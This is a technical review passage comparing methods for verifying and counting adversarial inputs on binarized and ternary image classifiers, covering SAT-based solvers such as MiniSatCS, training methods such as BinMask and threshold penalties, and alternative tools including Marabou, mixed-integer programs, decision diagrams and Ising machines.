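Narodytska and colleagues report speedups of 10 to 20 times over earlier work, for both verification and counting. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the networks differed as well as the formulas. It is also unclear whether the new networks should count as larger. They have more neurons and more total weights than the 2017 network, but the formula contains only non-zero weights, and they have about a tenth to a fifth as many of those. The 2017 network had almost 198,000 weights, all non-zero.

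The inputs are also simple because the network binarizes them first, as in 2017. A pixel that could take 11 values at a radius of 5 has at most two afterwards, so a radius of 20 grey levels is a much easier test than for a network that takes the full pixel values. Sparse networks don't have to binarize their inputs, though. Jia and Rinard trained the same architecture on images with 11 grey levels and reached 97.14% accuracy on MNIST with 18,000 non-zero weights.

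The method also requires retraining, so it can't verify an already deployed network. Narodytska and colleagues acknowledge that access to the training procedure is a strong assumption, but expect designers to accept it if accuracy doesn't drop.

Stabilization can reduce robustness as well as accuracy on unaltered images. On MNIST at radius 5, Glucose found adversarial inputs for 13 of 100 images when the network was ternary with an L1 penalty, and for 43 of 100 when it was also stabilized. If at least 95 queries were settled in the first case, as they were in nearly all settings, then at least 82 images were robust without stabilization, compared with at most 57 with it. This is also the case in which stabilization enlarged the formula, and some of the speedup may come from attacks being easier to find.

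Stabilization doesn't always have this effect. When Xiao and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, the share of test images they could prove robust rose in every setting. For the largest radius on CIFAR-10, it rose from 7% to 20%, mainly because the verifier finished more proofs in time. But accuracy on unaltered images fell from 51% to 40%. Narodytska and colleagues didn't report any adversarial training, so nothing comparable in their training pushed the networks toward robustness.

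### Counting adversarial inputs

A SAT solver can show that an adversarial input exists, while a model counter estimates how many there are. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* describes how the approximate counter ApproxMC adds random constraints that each cut the set of solutions roughly in half. If 50 solutions remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 50 × 2²⁰, or about 52 million. With the usual settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with at least 80% probability.

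Narodytska and colleagues ran ApproxMC3 for up to 600 seconds per image at radius 5, on images they already knew to be vulnerable. It finished for 70% to 100% of these images, depending on the network and dataset. On average, 4% to 7% of the allowed inputs were adversarial on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 16% or 17% on the dataset with photo backgrounds. Neither sparsity nor stabilization changed these shares much.

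The counter gives every pattern of binarized pixels equal weight, so the shares are not the probability that random noise makes the network misclassify an image. For example, a pixel that crosses its threshold at only one of 11 allowed grey levels still counts as equally likely to be −1 or +1. The averages also leave out images with no adversarial inputs.

For comparison, Narodytska and colleagues cite *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019). They write that counting in that study took 24 hours for a network with about 50,000 parameters and failed on a large fraction of the queries. This is true only of the hardest queries. Baluta and colleagues tested binary networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, with a limit of 24 hours per formula. Their tool solved 1,025 of 1,056 formulas (97%), most of them within 12 hours. The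 failures were concentrated in the largest network, where 17 of 30 queries ran out of time when five pixels of a 10 × 10 black-and-white image could flip.

A faster counter can also help when the weights aren't sparse. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* reports that a counter with built-in support for neurons finished 832 of 960 robustness queries from the benchmark of Baluta and colleagues within 5,000 seconds. A version that first translates the neurons into clauses finished 663.

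### Sparsity or the third weight value?

Narodytska and colleagues didn't test whether ternary weights help for any reason other than sparsity. A suitable control would be a network with weights of −1 and +1 in which each neuron connects to only a few inputs. If its missing connections were in the same places as the ternary network's zeros, its hidden layers would produce the same formula, because a missing connection and a zero weight both leave out a literal. The reduction in formula size from ternary weights must therefore come from sparsity.

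A rough calculation supports this. In the ternary MNIST network, 5.1% of the weights are non-zero. If they were spread evenly, each counter would shrink to about 0.26% of its size, and the 48 million variables estimated for the three later hidden layers would fall to about 128,000. The actual formula has 63,000 variables in total, so sparsity is more than enough to explain the reduction.

The third value itself adds only a little work for the solver, through the copied variables in the output layer. Its benefit is in training, where it lets the network learn which inputs each neuron should ignore. The results show that the network can do this with little or no loss of accuracy, but not whether removing connections by another method would work as well.

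Evidence from real-valued networks also suggests that sparsity makes verification easier. Even with an hour per image, Xiao and colleagues could prove an adversarially trained network robust on only 19% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.1. After they added an L1 penalty and removed weights smaller than 0.001, they could prove robustness on 89% of images with a limit of two minutes each.

However, the total number of zeros doesn't reliably predict solving time. Jia and Rinard compared small convolutional networks with ternary weights and similar overall sparsity. They found that some took two to five orders of magnitude longer to verify because threshold ternarization had left their convolutional layers much denser than the rest.

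## How much do a special-purpose solver and solver-friendly training help?

Sparse weights made a fully connected network verifiable, but the solver still had to process thousands of clauses that only encoded counting, and it often could not verify convolutional networks with ternary weights. Jia and Rinard addressed both problems with EEV (NeurIPS 2020). EEV combines MiniSatCS, a SAT solver that treats a whole neuron as one constraint, with training methods that produce networks this solver can verify quickly. On identical networks, MiniSatCS was on average 40 times faster than the general-purpose solvers they tried. The training methods helped even more, cutting the mean solving time from 47 minutes to 5 milliseconds in the most extreme case.

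### A solver that counts

MiniSatCS is a modified version of MiniSat, a small and widely used SAT solver. For each neuron, it stores the literals, the threshold, and counts of the literals that are currently true and false. Whenever a variable gets a value, the solver updates the counts for the neurons that use it, so it can check whether any other values follow without rereading all the literals.

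Suppose a neuron's output y is true exactly when at least three of the five literals a, b, c, d and e are true. In target-inferring, the solver derives the output from the inputs. If three literals are true, y must be true. If three are false, y must be false, because at most two can be true. In operand-inferring, the solver uses the output to derive the remaining inputs. If y is true and two literals are false, the other three must be true. If y is false and two literals are true, the other three must be false.

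Suppose the solver has set a to true, b to false and c to true. The counters for true and false inputs are at two and one, so the solver can't infer anything yet. If a later layer forces y to be false, d and e must also be false. The solver can write the reason d is false as an ordinary clause, (y or not a or not c or not d), so clause learning works as it does in any other SAT solver.

For the same neuron, a sequential counter needs up to 15 auxiliary variables and about 60 clauses. It allows the same inferences as MiniSatCS, but only through chains of auxiliary variables, so MiniSatCS reduces bookkeeping without allowing stronger inferences. MiniSatCS also lacks variables for partial counts, such as "at least two of the first three", which an ordinary solver can use in the clauses it learns. So it wasn't obvious in advance that built-in counting would be faster.

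Jia and Rinard made two smaller changes. When MiniSatCS guesses a variable's value, it picks one at random, whereas MiniSat normally reuses the variable's last value. MiniSatCS also keeps the network's constraints in memory and reuses them for every image, which made preparation about ten times faster for large networks. Integer-programming verifiers usually can't do this, because they compute new neuron bounds for each image.

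### Comparison with general-purpose solvers

The tests used binarized versions of two convolutional networks from Xiao and colleagues. The small one has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and about 4,800 hidden neurons on MNIST. The large one has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, and about 48,000 hidden neurons. "Robust" networks went through adversarial training, and "undefended" ones did not.

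The table gives mean solving times in seconds over 40 random test images, with a limit of one hour per image. Z3 is an SMT solver that also accepts pseudo-Boolean constraints, and MiniSat used the sequential counter. All the networks have ternary weights. Threshold ternarization produced the fourth network's weights, and the methods described below produced the others.

| Network | MiniSatCS | RoundingSat | Z3 | MiniSat |
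|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, undefended | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, large, undefended | 0.66 | 34 | 147 | 226 |
| MNIST, large, robust | 0.005 | 0.088 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, small, undefended | 0.27 | 0.36 | 412 | 327 |
| CIFAR-10, large, undefended | 1.4 | 19 | 3,515 | 168 |

The RoundingSat column exists because of the peer review. The first version of the paper compared MiniSatCS only with MiniSat and Z3. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Jia and Rinard objected that pseudo-Boolean solvers could already count without auxiliary variables, and that more compact encodings than the sequential counter existed. The meta-review of Jia and Rinard added that two inequalities are enough to express a neuron. For the neuron above, they are

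a + b + c + d + e ≥ 3y and a + b + c + d + e ≤ 2 + 3y

If y is 1, at least three literals must be true, and if y is 0, at most two can be. The reviewer expected a smaller speedup against this baseline.

Jia and Rinard added RoundingSat and a second encoding for MiniSat, cardinality networks, to the final version of their paper. The second encoding was faster than the sequential counter on one network and slower on another. RoundingSat was faster than MiniSat on every network in the table, but MiniSatCS was faster still, usually by a factor of 13 to 90.

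The smallest gap in average time was a factor of 1.35, on the small undefended CIFAR-10 network. A few slow queries dominate that average, and the median times, 0.006 and 0.098 seconds, are much further apart. On two large CIFAR-10 networks that aren't in the table, RoundingSat took about 1.5 and 2 times as long. These averages understate the difference because RoundingSat timed out more often and each timeout counts as only an hour. Jia and Rinard's released code includes trained networks and scripts for rerunning RoundingSat and Z3.

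### A faster successor

In 2025, *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* built the same two inference rules into a more modern solver, CryptoMiniSat. The resulting solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, also learns shorter clauses. If y is false in the example above but four of the five literals are true, MiniSatCS includes all four in the clause it learns, although any three are enough for the contradiction. CryptoMiniSat-BNN includes only three, and the shorter clause rules out more combinations. Both solvers answered all 960 robustness queries about small binary-weight networks, but CryptoMiniSat-BNN was about twice as fast. Its slowest query took 75 seconds, compared with 309 for MiniSatCS.

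In the same tests, CryptoMiniSat-BNN's lead over pseudo-Boolean solvers appears to depend a lot on the benchmark. On the 125 queries that have no adversarial input, the pseudo-Boolean solver RoundingSat solved 123 and was on average only three times slower than CryptoMiniSat-BNN. CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver that works on clauses, solved 77 and was 26 times slower.

CryptoMiniSat-BNN also produces a proof whenever it finds no adversarial input, and a separate, formally verified program checks it. The checker confirmed 124 of the 125 answers within the time limit. While building this system, the developers found a bug in their solver, which sometimes reversed a neuron's literals without updating the lists that track them and then derived false conclusions. MiniSatCS relies on similar bookkeeping but can't produce proofs, so a similar bug there would be hard to notice.

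Work on other solvers has also continued. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) mentions the SAT approach but measures its progress against earlier integer programs.

### Two ways to get ternary weights

Threshold ternarization uses one full-precision number to decide both whether a connection exists and what sign it has. Jia and Rinard point out that a weight can therefore change from +1 to −1 only by passing through the range that maps to 0, even when the network needs the connection throughout. All layers also share the same threshold T, although convolutional and fully connected layers behave differently in training. They suspect the shared threshold is why convolutional layers end up much denser than the rest.

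Their alternative, BinMask, gives each weight a second trainable number, the mask. The sign of the first number sets the weight to +1 or −1, and the sign of the mask determines whether that weight is kept or replaced with zero. All masks start positive, and a small penalty on positive masks leads the network to drop connections. The finished weights are still −1, 0 or +1, so MiniSatCS treats both kinds of network the same way. The networks differ only in the positions of the zeros and the signs of the remaining weights.

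The next table compares the two methods on the small undefended MNIST network.

| | Threshold ternarization | BinMask |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros in first convolutional layer | 16% | 91% |
| Zeros in second convolutional layer | 40% | 90% |
| Zeros in first fully connected layer | 84% | 83% |
| Zeros in output layer | 36% | 92% |
| Zeros overall | 81% | 84% |
| Test accuracy | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Mean solving time | 756 s | 0.002 s |
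| Median solving time | 4.3 s | 0.002 s |

The overall shares are similar because the first fully connected layer holds 94% of the weights. But a convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position in the image, and the formula needs a separate constraint for each position. The second convolutional layer has only 5% of the weights but about two thirds of the connections. Each neuron in that layer has about 154 inputs to count with threshold ternarization and 26 with BinMask. Over the whole network, BinMask reduces the number of connections to count from roughly 309,000 to 71,000.

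So a formula about a quarter of the size took one two-thousandth of the time in the median case. The ratio of the means is almost 400,000, but six of the 40 queries on the first network hit the one-hour limit and make up most of its average. MiniSatCS also proved 52% of the images robust on the BinMask network and none on the first, where it finished 85% of the queries. Some of the speedup may therefore come from the BinMask network's greater robustness rather than its smaller formula.

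Jia and Rinard ran a more careful comparison on robust versions of the small MNIST network. They trained one ternarized network to match the accuracy of the BinMask network and another to match its sparsity:

| | Test accuracy | Zeros | Mean solving time | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternarized, similar accuracy | 94.7% | 80% | 187 s | 30% |
| Ternarized, similar sparsity | 89.5% | 93% | 0.005 s | 35% |
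| BinMask | 94.3% | 94% | 0.001 s | 52% |

Threshold ternarization can produce networks that are nearly as fast to verify as BinMask's, but they are less accurate. On the robust small CIFAR-10 network, both methods reached about 95% zeros and the solving times were almost the same, but BinMask was five percentage points more accurate.

One reviewer asked why a separate mask should help at all. In *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask*, Jia and Rinard (2023) later explained more fully that a connection that the mask removes keeps its old weight, apart from some decay, so training can restore it where it left off. They also applied BinMask to ordinary real-valued networks, where it was competitive with methods designed specifically for pruning weights or selecting inputs.

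### Lowering the thresholds

BinMask alone did not make the large network quick to verify. On undefended MNIST, it raised the share of zeros in the four convolutional layers from 9–28% to 61–84%, but the mean solving time stayed above 2,500 seconds. Jia and Rinard attribute this to the neurons' high thresholds, which averaged 115 with threshold ternarization and 119 with BinMask.

Their remedy, cardinality bound decay, adds a term to the training loss for each neuron with threshold b:

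η × max(b − 5, 0)

The penalty, scaled by the constant η, is zero for thresholds up to 5 and increases with the threshold above that. Training can lower a threshold by changing the batch normalization constants or reducing the number of negative weights.

A low threshold makes a sequential counter narrower, which helps solvers that need clauses, and it lets MiniSatCS infer the output from fewer literals. It also makes the output more predictable. Of the 32 ways to set five literals, 16 make at least three of them true, but 31 make at least one true. A neuron with a threshold of one therefore hardly ever changes its output, which makes the search easier, but the neuron also carries less information.

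The next table shows the effect of adding the penalty to BinMask on the large network, again for 40 images. The radius is 0.1 for the undefended and 0.3 for the robust MNIST network, and 2/255 and 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Large network | Test accuracy | Mean solving time | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 98.9% → 96.9% | 2,596 s → 0.66 s | 2% → 70% |
| MNIST, robust | 98.9% → 96.3% | 2,443 s → 0.005 s | 5% → 52% |
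| CIFAR-10, undefended | 67.5% → 63.2% | 300 s → 1.4 s | 0% → 0% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 53.9% → 38.8% | 206 s → 0.009 s | 0% → 20% |

Accuracy fell by two to four points on three of the networks and by 15 on the fourth. The share of images on which the fourth network was provably robust also rose from zero to 20%. Robust networks tend to be less accurate on ordinary images, so the penalty alone may not explain the whole drop.

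The highest thresholds seem to affect solving time more than the average does, and a few neurons with high thresholds are apparently enough to keep the search slow. On undefended MNIST, the penalty lowered the average threshold to about 4 with both methods of getting ternary weights. But the highest threshold was 22 with BinMask and 146 with threshold ternarization, and the second network still took 886 seconds per image. A penalty ten times as strong lowered that network's average threshold to 3.2 and its solving time to 342 seconds, but its highest threshold was 158 and its accuracy fell to 93%.

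### Training against a better attack

Adversarial training needs an attack that is good at finding adversarial inputs. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping the image within the allowed radius. In a binarized network this direction isn't well defined, because the sign function is flat everywhere except at the jump. Training and attacks therefore use a substitute gradient that treats the sign function as a sloping line.

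In the first version of their paper, Jia and Rinard found that testing with attacks such as PGD can badly overstate robustness. Their large CIFAR-10 network withstood PGD at a radius of 8/255 on 34% of the test images. MiniSatCS settled every query and proved only 0.15% of the images robust, so PGD had missed adversarial inputs for almost all the images that had seemed safe.

The final version replaces the made-up gradient with adaptive gradient cancelling. Gradient cancelling suppresses the gradient at neurons whose weighted sum is far from the point where their output flips, since a small change in the image is unlikely to affect them. In the adaptive version, Jia and Rinard chose the strength of this suppression at the start of training by trying seven settings between 0.6 and 3.0 and keeping the one that let PGD fool the network most often.

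The same CIFAR-10 architecture then withstood PGD on 26% of the images, and MiniSatCS proved it robust on 23%. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the share of images on which the large network was provably robust rose from 22% to 78%. Other training settings also changed between the two versions, including the strength of the penalty on thresholds for CIFAR-10, so the new gradient may not account for all of the improvement.

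PGD still did not reliably identify the more robust network. At a radius of 0.1, the large MNIST network trained for that radius did slightly better against PGD than the one trained for 0.3 (95.5% against 94.8%), but MiniSatCS proved it robust on fewer images (91.7% against 93.7%).

Robust networks were also easier to verify. At a radius of 0.3, MiniSatCS took 0.127 seconds per image on the large MNIST network trained for a radius of 0.1, and 0.004 seconds on the one trained for 0.3. This speedup makes robust training relevant to a paper about efficient verification, although one reviewer thought it was out of place there.

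### How the results compare with real-valued networks

For the main results, Jia and Rinard ran MiniSatCS on all 10,000 test images of each dataset, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The table compares these results with those of Xiao and colleagues for real-valued networks with the same layers, which an MILP-based verifier checked under the same limit. The last column adds the time needed to set up the constraints.

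| Radius | Network | Test accuracy | Verifiable accuracy | Solving time | With setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | EEV, small | 97.4% | 89.3% | 0.0004 s | 0.016 s |
| | EEV, large | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.0025 s | 0.11 s |
| | Real-valued, small | 98.7% | 94.3% | 0.49 s | 5.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | EEV, small | 94.3% | 66.4% | 0.0006 s | 0.015 s |
| | EEV, large | 96.4% | 77.6% | 0.0039 s | 0.12 s |
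| | Real-valued, small | 97.3% | 80.7% | 2.8 s | 7.1 s |
| | Real-valued, large | 97.5% | 59.6% | 37 s | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | EEV, small | 46.6% | 26.1% | 0.0013 s | 0.027 s |
| | EEV, large | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0.0097 s | 0.18 s |
| | Real-valued, small | 61.1% | 45.9% | 13.5 s | 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EEV, small | 37.8% | 18.9% | 0.0014 s | 0.033 s |
| | EEV, large | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.0090 s | 0.18 s |
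| | Real-valued, small | 40.5% | 20.3% | 22 s | 61 s |
| | Real-valued, large | 42.8% | 19.8% | 20 s | 422 s |

EEV solved queries about 1,200 to 16,000 times faster than was reported for real-valued networks with the same layers. Setup takes up most of EEV's total time, and including it reduces the factor to about 340 to 2,400. The comparison is rough because Jia and Rinard copied the real-valued results from the other paper and didn't rerun them on their own computer. The real-valued results for the large network also cover only the first 1,000 images, and each EEV network comes from a single training run. Still, none of this could plausibly explain a factor of several hundred.

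EEV is faster but less accurate. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the small real-valued network classifies 61% of the images correctly, compared with 47% for EEV, and its verifiable accuracy is also much higher. EEV has higher verifiable accuracy only when its large network is used at the larger radii. On MNIST at 0.3, it beats the large real-valued network, whose verifier timed out on 24% of the images, but not the small one. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it beats both by two to three points. If a minute per image is acceptable, the real-valued network is the better choice in most of these settings, although floating-point errors can undermine its proofs.

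Rounding the inputs also makes the binarized networks' task easier. Jia and Rinard chose rounding steps slightly more than twice the largest radius they tested, 0.61 for MNIST and 0.064 for CIFAR-10. With a step of 0.61, an MNIST pixel has only three possible values after rounding, and a black pixel stays black unless it rises above 0.305. At a radius of 0.3, an attacker therefore can't affect the fully black pixels, which make up most of a typical MNIST image.

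The proofs are still valid, because the rounding is part of the network. But at a radius of 0.31, all of those pixels could change, so the result for 0.3 is weak evidence of robustness at slightly larger radii. CIFAR-10 pixels keep 17 possible values per colour, so the effect is weaker there. The ablation experiments vary the solver and the training method but not the rounding step, so they don't measure how much the rounding reduces accuracy or increases robustness.

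Fast solving makes more complicated queries practical. In the first version of the paper, Jia and Rinard combined the small and large MNIST networks into a system that rejects an image when the two disagree, so an attacker has to make both networks give the same wrong answer. At a radius of 0.3, attacks existed for 64% of the images on the small network, 78% on the large one, and 47% on the combination. Each query about the combination took 2.3 seconds on average, hardly more than for the large network alone.

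The NeurIPS reviewers of Jia and Rinard also noted that CIFAR-10 is still a small benchmark, and one suggested using the spare speed to verify larger binarized networks that might match real-valued ones in accuracy. The table gives little support for the idea that larger networks would close that gap. The large CIFAR-10 network has ten times as many hidden neurons as the small one, but its test accuracy is less than a percentage point higher at 2/255 and almost three points lower at 8/255. However, only the large network was trained with the penalty on thresholds, so the extra neurons may have helped more than these figures show.

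## What other solvers have been tried on binary-activation networks?

A SAT encoding needs every hidden activation to be Boolean, but many networks called binarized have some that aren't. Designers often leave the first layer's outputs unbinarized to improve accuracy, or put layers such as max pooling between the binary ones. Solvers that work with real numbers can handle these mixed networks. Researchers have also tried decision diagrams, which can count adversarial inputs exactly, and annealing hardware, which might find adversarial inputs faster.

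### Marabou and case splitting

Amir and colleagues extended Marabou, an SMT-based verifier for real-valued networks, to support the sign function. Each sign neuron gets two real variables, b for its weighted sum and f for its output. The solver first finds values that satisfy only the linear constraints, then repairs any neuron whose f doesn't match the sign of b. In the paper's example, the first assignment has b = 1, f = −1 and a network output of 2f = −2. Marabou changes f to 1, which violates the output equation, so it then changes the output to 2.

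If the repairs don't converge, Marabou splits the neuron into two cases, one with b ≥ 0 and f = 1, the other with b < 0 and f = −1. Each case is linear, so once every neuron has been split, only linear programs remain. These are easy to solve, but there can be exponentially many. In practice, Marabou replaces b < 0 with b ≤ −ε for a small constant ε, so the method is exact only if ε is small enough that the solver doesn't miss a counterexample with b between −ε and 0.

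Good bounds avoid many of these splits. If b can't be negative for any allowed input, f is always 1. If b can range from a negative l to a positive u, the solver can still confine f to a trapezoid:

−1 ≤ f ≤ 1, f ≤ 1 + 2b/|l|, f ≥ −1 + 2b/u

Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons have the sums 3x + 1 and −4x + 2, and the network adds their outputs. Each neuron can output −1 for some x, so interval analysis, which treats them separately, shows only that the total is at least −2. The trapezoids link both outputs to x, and a linear program then shows that the total is at least −8/9. The total can only be −2, 0 or 2, so it must be 0 or 2.

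Marabou can also divide a query among several processors by splitting on a sign neuron. It gives priority to neurons in early layers whose range is roughly symmetric around zero. Splitting a range of −10 to 10 at zero gives two similar subproblems, while splitting −10 to 1 may give one hard and one easy.

Marabou's variables are real numbers, so the same query can contain sign neurons, ReLU neurons, max pooling and real-valued weights. Amir and colleagues tested two networks, with eight processor cores per query. The first, for MNIST, had hidden layers of 50, 50, 50, 50, 10 and 10 neurons, no sign function in its first layer, and an accuracy of 90%. Marabou settled 458 of 500 queries within 5,000 seconds each when it split on neurons, and 218 when it used its default strategy of halving the range of an input pixel.

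These 458 answers include both proofs and adversarial inputs. It is unclear how hard the queries were, because the radii ran from 0.1 to 15 although the paper describes the pixels as scaled from 0 to 1. If the radii use that scale, half of the queries would allow any image. If they are in grey levels, the largest is only about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale.

The second network was a small XNOR-Net that classified 71% of Fashion-MNIST images correctly. It had two binary convolutional layers, with three and two filters, plus max pooling and a fully connected output layer. At radii from 0.05 to 0.3, Marabou settled 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. It proved robustness in 138 cases, taking 9 seconds on average, and found adversarial inputs in 65, taking 22 minutes on average. The proofs that finished were probably those where the bounds fixed most of the neurons.

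Amir and colleagues describe their work with Marabou as the first verification of a network with both binarized and non-binarized layers. They left a comparison with SAT-based verifiers to future work. For strictly binarized networks, their results give no reason to prefer Marabou, since MiniSatCS settled queries about much larger networks in milliseconds.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer encoding can also include real-valued layers. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2021), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, use the switch variable d introduced earlier, but replace the very large constant M with a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the weighted sum s:

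l × d ≤ s ≤ u × (1 − d) and f = 1 − 2d

Here f is the neuron's output, so d is 1 when the output is −1. When s = 0, d can take either value, although the sign function outputs +1. The solver may therefore report a counterexample that the real network doesn't have, but any proof of robustness is still valid. If s is always an integer, requiring s ≤ −1 when d is 1 removes the problem.

Lazarus and Kochenderfer compute the bounds l and u from the number of inputs. A neuron with 100 inputs of −1 or +1 has a sum s between −100 and 100, which is correct but often much too wide. Tighter bounds matter because the solver begins by letting d be a fraction. Substituting d = (1 − f)/2 into the constraints gives exactly Marabou's trapezoid. Suppose s can't exceed 4. At s = 3, the wide bound of 100 implies only that f is at least −0.94, while a bound of 4 implies that f is at least 0.5. With better bounds,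 the solver can discard more cases without splitting them. If the bounds show that s can't change sign, d becomes a constant.

They compared a binarized MNIST network with a full-precision one, with a limit of 120 seconds per query:

| Radius | Network | Mean time | Longest time | Timeouts | Verifiable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Binarized | 0.22 s | 3.2 s | 0% | 88.2% |
| | Full-precision | 5.47 s | 28.1 s | 0.05% | 94.3% |
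| 0.3 | Binarized | 0.19 s | 4.5 s | 0% | 61.8% |
| | Full-precision | 7.12 s | 41.3 s | 1.02% | 80.7% |

The paper reports a speedup of about 10 times, which fits the longest times, while the mean times differ by factors of 25 and 37. However, the paper doesn't state the size of either network. The full-precision network's mean times and verifiable accuracies also match, up to rounding, those that Xiao and colleagues had published for their small convolutional network, so they may come from that publication rather than from a new run on the same computer. The binarized network's queries are also easier because it first reduces each pixel to black or white.

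The other test used a controller that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Proving that the full-precision controller satisfied the chosen safety property took 41 seconds. Proving the same for a binarized controller with 8-bit inputs took 5.7 seconds. A binarized controller with full-precision inputs violated the property, and its query took 2.4 seconds. The paper's speedup of about 20 times compares this last controller with the full-precision one. For the two controllers that satisfied the property, the speedup was about 7 times, based on one query each.

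### Running several solvers at once

Different solvers may be fast on different queries, so one option is to run several in parallel and take the first answer. *Portfolio solver for verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Kovásznai, Gajdár and Narodytska, 2021) presents a tool that does this with SAT, SMT and mixed-integer solvers. Its best combination was the SMT solver Z3 and MiniCARD, a SAT solver that accepts cardinality constraints directly.

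MiniCARD has no built-in "if and only if", so the tool writes each neuron as a pair of inequalities, with repeated literals in place of coefficients. For the neuron whose output y is true exactly when at least two of x0, not-x1 and x2 are true, the first inequality is

x0 + (not x1) + x2 + (not y) + (not y) ≥ 2

The second inequality covers the opposite direction in the same way, with all the literals negated.

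The tests used the same hidden-layer sizes as the 2017 network of Narodytska and colleagues, as well as a larger network with layers of 300, 200, 150, 100 and 100 neurons. Each setting used 200 MNIST images and a limit of 300 seconds per query. The table shows how many queries the tool settled and the average time.

| Network | Solvers | Radius 1 | Radius 3 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | MiniCARD, Z3 | 195 (27 s) | 198 (10 s) | 200 (9 s) |
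| | MiniCARD, Z3, Gurobi | 192 (26 s) | 197 (13 s) | 198 (10 s) |
| Larger | MiniCARD, Z3 | 191 (29 s) | 197 (24 s) | 198 (14 s) |
| | MiniCARD, Z3, Gurobi | 192 (32 s) | 192 (26 s) | 199 (14 s) |

On the smaller architecture, MiniCARD and Z3 solved 9 to 15 more queries at each radius than the 2017 SAT encoding, without the split search or a first pass over influential pixels. However, these runs used a newly trained network and a different computer.

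Adding the integer-programming solver Gurobi as a third solver usually lowered the number of queries settled. The computer had only two cores, so Gurobi probably took processing time from the other two solvers. Kovásznai and colleagues chart each solver's share of the wins, but they don't give exact numbers or separate proofs from adversarial inputs. The results therefore don't show which solver suits which kind of query, or how much the combination improves on MiniCARD alone.

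The tool can also check whether two networks always agree. Kovásznai and colleagues changed two or five output-layer weights in each of 20 copies of a network and compared the copies with the original. MiniCARD and Z3 settled 19 of the 20 queries with two changed weights, taking 92 seconds on average, and all 20 queries with five changed weights, taking 65 seconds on average.

### Decision diagrams

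A binary decision diagram is a graph that tests one Boolean variable at a time and follows one of two arrows until it reaches "true" or "false". *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows that the diagram for "at least k of n" needs at most k × (n − k + 1) test nodes, which is four for "at least two of three". The tool combines the diagrams of all the neurons into one diagram per class. It can then count exactly how many allowed inputs the network assigns to each class, in time proportional to the size of the diagram. Building the diagram is difficult because combining two diagrams can multiply their sizes. The tool limits this growth by considering only the activations that earlier layers can produce.

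BDD4BNN handled networks with up to 784 inputs, four hidden layers and 200 hidden neurons in total, with a limit of eight hours per diagram. Its input regions allow a fixed number of pixel flips, or any change to chosen pixels. It was 5 to 1,340 times faster than the approximate counter of Baluta and colleagues, and its counts are exact. An earlier method by Shih, Darwiche and Choi learns the diagram mostly by treating the network as a black box. According to the BDD4BNN paper, that method could handle only toy networks, such as one with 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 2 outputs.

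Approximate counting has also improved since then. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* reports fully certified counts for 86% of its queries, compared with 4% for the best earlier method. An exact count is therefore most useful when an error of up to a factor of 1.8 is too large, or when someone has many questions about the same region.

### Polynomial relaxations

In *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe the sign function with polynomials instead of case splits. The output f of a neuron with weighted sum s satisfies f² = 1 and f × s ≥ 0. Finding the worst allowed input under these constraints is as hard as before, so they relax the problem to a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices. Because each neuron depends only on the layer before it, they can replace one huge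 matrix with many smaller ones.

The solution is a lower bound on the lead of the correct class. The network is robust if the bound is positive, but it may still be robust if the bound is negative, so the method is sound but incomplete. The method also works with continuous inputs and Euclidean distance, which a purely Boolean encoding can't express directly.

### Ising machines

Ising machines search for the lowest value, or "energy", of a quadratic function of many two-valued variables. Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, translate a robustness query into this form. The energy is the number of flipped pixels plus a squared penalty for each constraint. For a neuron that outputs true when at least two of the literals p, q and r are true, the penalty is

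(p + q + r − 2y − a)²

Here 2y + a is the count as a two-bit binary number, with the output y as its upper bit. If two literals are true, the penalty is zero only when y is 1 and a is 0. This works because the threshold is half of a power of two. Every neuron therefore needs 3, 7, 15 or another 2ᵐ − 1 inputs, so the 784 pixels of an MNIST image have to be padded to 1,023.

An assignment with no penalties is an adversarial input, which anyone can check by running the network. But these machines are heuristic, so failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Even a perfect solver could give the wrong answer with the penalties that Singh and colleagues used. Breaking one constraint can add as little energy as flipping one pixel, so an invalid assignment may have the lowest energy when every real attack needs several flips. Larger penalties would prevent this. The lowest-energy solutions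 that Singh and colleagues found did satisfy all the constraints.

Those experiments show only that the machines can find attacks. A heuristic called the free energy machine found a valid attack on each of the four networks tested. The largest had 1,023 inputs, 7 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and classified 66% of the images correctly. An attacker could flip up to 128 of its black-and-white input pixels.

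Singh and colleagues also tried specialized hardware on a smaller two-class network. Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a non-quantum chip, found an attack in 0.37 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for simulated annealing on a normal computer and 61 seconds for Gurobi. The best result from D-Wave's quantum annealer satisfied only 356 of 1,273 constraints. Each of its qubits connects to few others, while the query links most variables to many others.

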